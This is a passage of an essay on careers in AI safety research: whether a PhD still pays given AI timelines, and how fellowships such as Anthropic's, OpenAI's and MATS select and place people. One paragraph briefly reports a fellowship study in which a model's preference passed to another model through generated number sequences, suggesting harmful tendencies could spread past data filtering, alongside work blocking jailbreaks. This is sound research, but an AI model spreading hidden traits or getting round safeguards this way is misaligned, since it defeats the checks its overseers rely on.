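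In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have changed their minds too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to suspect that extra computing power for experiments explained much of the acceleration. He also doubts how much AI speeds up researchers. Anthropic's staff had reported speed-ups of up to 12 times in informal polls, but OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the newest models, and he thinks their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to match experts in other fields.

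Someone can doubt a 2027 date without expecting one as late as 2032, though. A student who starts in autumn 2027 and takes four to six years will finish between 2031 and 2033. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is still before the student would finish. For anyone who shares these forecasts, a full PhD looks like a poor choice by Gleave's own test. It looks much better to someone who expects a long pause in AI development or thinks the forecasters are badly wrong.

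Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic told a conference at Stanford in June 2026 that if artificial general intelligence arrives within three years, the path from PhD to postdoc to tenure is no longer a safe plan. A single prompt might soon outdo a result that took someone two years, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), a Chinese report of the talk. *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) replies to a similar warning from an Anthropic researcher, arguing that society will value trustworthy people who can keep up with the machines and direct them.

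Phillip Isola, who supervises PhD students at MIT, makes a related case in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026). He expects that people will need almost as long as before to understand a subject deeply, and that such people will still be needed even if AI becomes smarter than they are. He tells students who worry about a five-year commitment that their job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, so if it moves they can move with it. That is a good reason to think a PhD will stay interesting, but it doesn't help someone who wants to finish training before the most dangerous systems arrive.

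80,000 Hours still advises that the decision to do a PhD "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". Its guide says that a person's fit with a particular PhD probably matters more than when transformative AI arrives, that students can do useful work along the way, and that they can drop out fairly easily if the outlook changes. It also argues that uncertainty about the date lowers the expected loss from delay. Simple arithmetic supports this. If transformative AI is certain to come in ten years, a five-year PhD uses up five working years. If it is equally likely to come in one year or in 19, the PhD uses up one year in the first case and five in the second, an average of three. But that one year might matter more than all the others if a short timeline leaves the most safety work undone. The guide's advice also assumes that transformative AI is plausible "by the end of the 2030s", much later than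 the dates people were debating in November 2026. The point about dropping out is stronger because it applies whichever forecast is right.

### Leaving a PhD early

Neel Nanda's own advice centers on leaving a PhD. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda, then 26, attributed his early success mostly to luck, then joked that skipping a five-year PhD had helped more than anything else. He had entered mechanistic interpretability when the field was tiny and growing fast, worked at Anthropic, and joined Google DeepMind expecting to do his own research, not manage anyone. A few months later, the team's lead stepped down and Nanda took over.

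Asked whether this was the wrong moment for a PhD, Nanda said it was complicated. He thinks people go wrong by assuming they have to finish. He sees a PhD as a place to learn, and thinks a student who gets a better offer, such as a research job at a serious organisation, should take a year's leave or drop out. He had recently persuaded Josh Engels to leave a PhD in interpretability a few years early and join his team, though he admitted he was "very biased" about whether that was the right decision.

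A lab hired Engels without a completed PhD, but he is a poor example of doing without one altogether, because the research he did as a PhD student had already convinced Nanda of his ability. The PhD had given him the time and setting for that research, and the final years would mainly have added the qualification. Someone with no lab offer yet who starts a PhD on a safety topic, intending to leave for a good job, may need far less than the full five years.

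Nanda agrees with much of Gleave's case. He said the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this because students can do what they want and "no one can really stop you". Industry managers less often allow that freedom. He also warned that the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they have no time for their students or never learned to manage people. Industry offers more resources and better engineering experience, but usually less autonomy. He thinks differences between teams typically matter more than the difference between industry and university, which is similar to Olah's advice to compare the particular groups on offer.

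## Fellowships, published work and competition, 2025 to 2026

Someone who has no lab offer and doesn't want to start a PhD can apply for a fellowship, a paid research placement lasting several months with an experienced mentor. The organisers check applicants' past work and references, test their technical skills and interview them. Fellows carry out a project under their mentor and usually try to publish it. If the mentor works at a lab, the lab can then base a hiring decision on months of research its own staff have watched.

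A PhD shows an employer that a university judged someone capable of research. After a fellowship, the lab has its own evidence of the person's ability and needs the university's judgment less. But the organisers have to choose fellows before seeing them work, so degrees may still affect who gets a fellowship.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

In December 2024, Anthropic announced a six-month pilot fellowship for 10 to 15 people, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals moving into AI safety. Anthropic's researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and the company wanted to give more people the chance to work with them. It hoped that every fellow would produce a paper as first or joint first author.

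More than 200 people had taken part in Anthropic's fellowship by November 2026, and the placement had been shortened to four months. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, prior machine learning experience or published papers. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it required fluent Python, full-time availability and an existing right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. Experience with machine learning research, language models or open-source projects was an advantage. Rumage (2026) reports in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that a relevant work history also improves an applicant's chances. Applicants without a PhD may therefore be competing with people who gained machine learning research experience during one.

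Mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor. Besides the weekly stipend in Rumage's title, fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing. They mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, not Anthropic's internal systems, so they may learn less about work inside the lab, but their results are presumably easier to publish.

In one project, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, but only when both models had the same starting point. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data. Another fellow found a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples, and the method became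 a key part of Anthropic's safeguards. Work like this shows a lab directly what a fellow can do, so the lab has little reason to consider where they studied.

Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% joined Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an unofficial copy of an earlier announcement. By November 2026, over 65% of fellows across the whole programme had published work and over 35% had joined Anthropic. The lower share of papers may mean little, because Anthropic now counts published work and some of the 200 fellows may not have had time to finish theirs. The drop in hiring is small, since one person in a cohort of 15 is almost seven percentage points. Across all cohorts, 35% of 200 fellows is 70 hires, or somewhat fewer if the 200 include current fellows.

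Cohorts may also have differed widely. Rumage puts the share of fellows who received a full-time offer at between 25% and 50%.

These percentages cover only people who had already won a place, so they don't measure an applicant's chance of a job. Anthropic's announcements don't give the number of applicants, but if it accepted one in 20 (an invented figure), fewer than two in 100 applicants would end up working there. Anthropic's policy on PhDs is clear, but its announcements give only the fellows' fields, such as physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, and not their degrees, so the share without a PhD is unknown.

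OpenAI has started a similar programme. In its April announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it would put research ability, technical judgment and execution ahead of specific credentials. It invited applicants from social science as well as computer science and required references. The first fellowship was due to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and OpenAI expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Fellows get a mentor, a stipend and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI calls this a pilot and doesn't mention jobs in the announcement, so it is too early to tell whether the fellowship leads to any.

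### Who gets into MATS

MATS, a nonprofit fellowship, has published much more about its fellows than either lab has. Its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In summer 2026 it offered 12 weeks of research with a $15,000 stipend and housing. MATS says about three quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. It accepts people of any nationality.

Only 10% of the 63 MATS fellows in the winter of 2023–24 had a PhD, and about 18% were working on one, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Another 30% had a master's degree or were studying for it, 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still at college, and 3% had no college education. MATS had told applicants that the ideal candidate had postgraduate-level technical research experience, though for some mentors engineering experience could take its place.

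The mentors judged that 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get an offer from a lab's safety team. At the end of the programme, over 60% of fellows still thought their publication record was an obstacle to a safety career. Fellows may learn a lot in a few months with a mentor but not always have enough time to finish a good paper.

In 2024 MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 20% had a PhD, 40% a master's and 40% a bachelor's as their highest degree. About half were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. Alumni who had done badly may have been less likely to reply. MATS didn't split the outcomes by degree, so it's unclear from the survey whether alumni without a PhD found it harder to get hired.

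### How MATS scored applicants in 2026

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May, is the most detailed account of how MATS chooses people. It is unsigned, but it uses applicants' records and mentors' private ratings and makes recommendations for the next round, so it probably came from someone working for or with MATS. It is unclear whether MATS endorses it. Some of its written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, so the tables are a better guide than the text, and MATS's own reports are safer to rely on than either.

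*How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. A first screen removed about 10% of them. After a second round of scoring, 804 were left to apply to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers, 5.7% of all applicants. Of the 1,683 who chose empirical research, the track closest to most lab safety work, 107 (about 6.4%) got an offer.

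Empirical applicants received a combined score in the second round, which a language model worked out from written criteria:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was weighted 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The research score counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, at 85% if it was adjacent and at 60% if it was distant.

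The formula has no term for a degree, though the language model may have counted research people did while earning one. The discount for distant work can matter more than the degree. Suppose, on an invented ten-point scale, that a physicist with a PhD scores 9 for research in a distant area and a self-taught applicant scores 6 for research on language models. The discount lowers the physicist's score to 5.4, below the self-taught applicant's 6.

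MATS presumably chose these weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?* uses the mentors' decisions to find weights that would have predicted them better. The new weights were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and 0% for machine learning engineering. The zero is surprising for a programme that trains machine learning researchers, but the result rests on only 65 people whom mentors ranked, and the two kinds of engineering overlap enough that the method may not separate them properly. The new weights were also not much better at predicting the decisions. Given one applicant whom mentors had ranked and one whom they hadn't, the original score placed the ranked applicant higher 67% of the time and the new score 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

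Mentors in interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills, while those working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. An applicant to an earlier round reported in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that mentors asked mostly about two relevant research projects and hardly at all about software engineering, and that the application took 31 hours.

### Did education predict performance?

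In the three cohorts before summer 2026, MATS used a general programming test from the company CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. This fits MATS's own report that 40% of the fellows it accepted for winter 2023–24 had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. But the paper also finds that, among those who got in, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

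Programming may still matter. Most people with poor scores never became fellows, so nobody knows how mentors would have rated them. The test may be good at screening out people who can't program but no help in choosing among those who can.

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests whether fellows' level of education, programming scores, technical background and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores predict their mentors' ratings. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. Together they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, so most of what made a fellow do well was not visible in the application. A PhD could still help a great deal with research in general. Fellows without one were admitted because something else about them was impressive, so comparing them with PhD holders leaves out everyone who had neither.

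Knowing who a fellow's referees are may help mentors a little more. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in one cohort, the 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the rest. The 40 with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the others. Both gaps could be due to chance in groups this small, but they don't support the idea that an academic's backing is what makes a good fellow.

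Anthropic designed a take-home exercise for some of the summer 2026 applicants, and *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the results for 87 of them and their combined scores. These applicants had already passed the earlier rounds, so the weakest were again missing and the result is similarly hard to interpret. Still, someone who just misses a place at one programme shouldn't take it as a verdict on whether a lab would hire them.

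### Papers, contacts and a new credential

A fellowship can also become a credential. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another of the unsigned analyses, reports a 2025 survey in which 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Alumni chose whether to take part, and those who did were probably more engaged and successful than those who didn't. The survey's employment figures are no use for estimating anyone's chances, and they disagree with the accompanying text. Even so, the answers suggest that fellows, like PhD students, benefit partly from what they learn and partly from having a credential that recruiters recognise.

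Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he gets more email than he can answer and wants strangers who write to him to put their most impressive facts first. These can be credentials, but he is often more interested in a large contribution to a useful open-source library, or specific help with a paper, than in membership of a particular lab. A good question about his research can work too. He was describing whose emails he answers, which is a lower bar than whom Google DeepMind hires, though a newcomer usually has to clear it first.

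He also thinks people write to the wrong person. The head of a team is its most visible member but also its busiest. A paper's first author, or someone who joined the team six months ago, is more likely to have time and can often give a beginner good advice. When people ask Nanda himself for mentoring, he usually replies that he does it through MATS.

His record as a mentor gives a rough sense of the odds after that. He had mentored about 50 people in four years, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. Seven in 50 is not a success rate, because others had gone into government and some had presumably not finished studying, but it does show that having a well-known mentor at a lab doesn't guarantee a job at one.

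### More applicants or a higher bar

MATS took 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24 and made offers to 5.7% of 2,203 in summer 2026. The number of applicants grew fivefold while the number of places only doubled. The acceptance rate doesn't measure the hiring bar, which is the ability someone has to show to get an offer, so the lower rate doesn't establish that the bar has risen.

If the new applicants were as able as the old ones, the admission standard must have risen. On a bell curve, the cutoff would have moved from about one standard deviation above the average (the top 15%) to about 1.6 (the top 5.7%). But if all the extra applicants were too weak to get in under the old standard, MATS would have had to fill twice as many places from the same number of good candidates, and the standard would have fallen even though the acceptance rate dropped by more than half.

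The first case is probably closer to the truth. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rising from 20% (about 240 people) to 28% (about 360) over the four cohorts before summer 2026. The text beside the table describes a trend towards fewer credentials, but the table shows the reverse. The figures for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so they are best ignored. An applicant without a PhD therefore faced more rivals who had one or were getting one, whatever weight MATS gave to the degree.

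Mentors' ratings, however, hardly changed. *MATS fellow selection* puts the average between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of those four cohorts. If fellows were getting much better, one might expect the ratings to rise, unless mentors were comparing each fellow with others they had met recently and expecting more.

Fellowship programs are adding places. MATS began running three fellowships a year in autumn 2026, and Anthropic has gone from a single pilot cohort to several cohorts a year. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the number of applicants grows.

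### AI and the value of engineering skill

Ziegler got into OpenAI in 2018 by showing that he could write reinforcement learning code and make it run. AI agents can now do much of that work. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). A lab in that position still needs people who can tell an agent what to build and notice when it has built the wrong thing, but it needs fewer people who are only quick at writing code.

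The 88% is a share of changes, though, not of working hours. If one engineer can steer five times as many changes as before, the same work takes a fifth of the engineers, even with a person involved in every change. A lab might instead keep everyone and run five times as many experiments, and we can't tell from the 88% which it would do.

Moving from engineering to research may not offer much protection. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Choosing experiments is a large part of research taste, the skill that Gleave most wanted people to get from a PhD. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks, and a research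 lead also has to decide which problems are worth working on.

AI has also made it easier to start. Nanda said in 2025 that language models were good at junior-level work in many fields and that anyone entering a field without them was making a mistake. But he thought people learning to program should write the code themselves and use the model only as a tutor. If every applicant can produce a tidy project with AI, reviewers will give less weight to the project and more to the opinion of a mentor who saw how the applicant made decisions. The unsigned MATS analysis found that people whose applications looked AI-written tended to do worse, although MATS had no explicit policy that would explain this.

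The labs' job advertisements since 2024 don't show a clear change in the bar for engineers. The advertisements were for different jobs, and three years of experience may mean something different when an agent writes most of the code.
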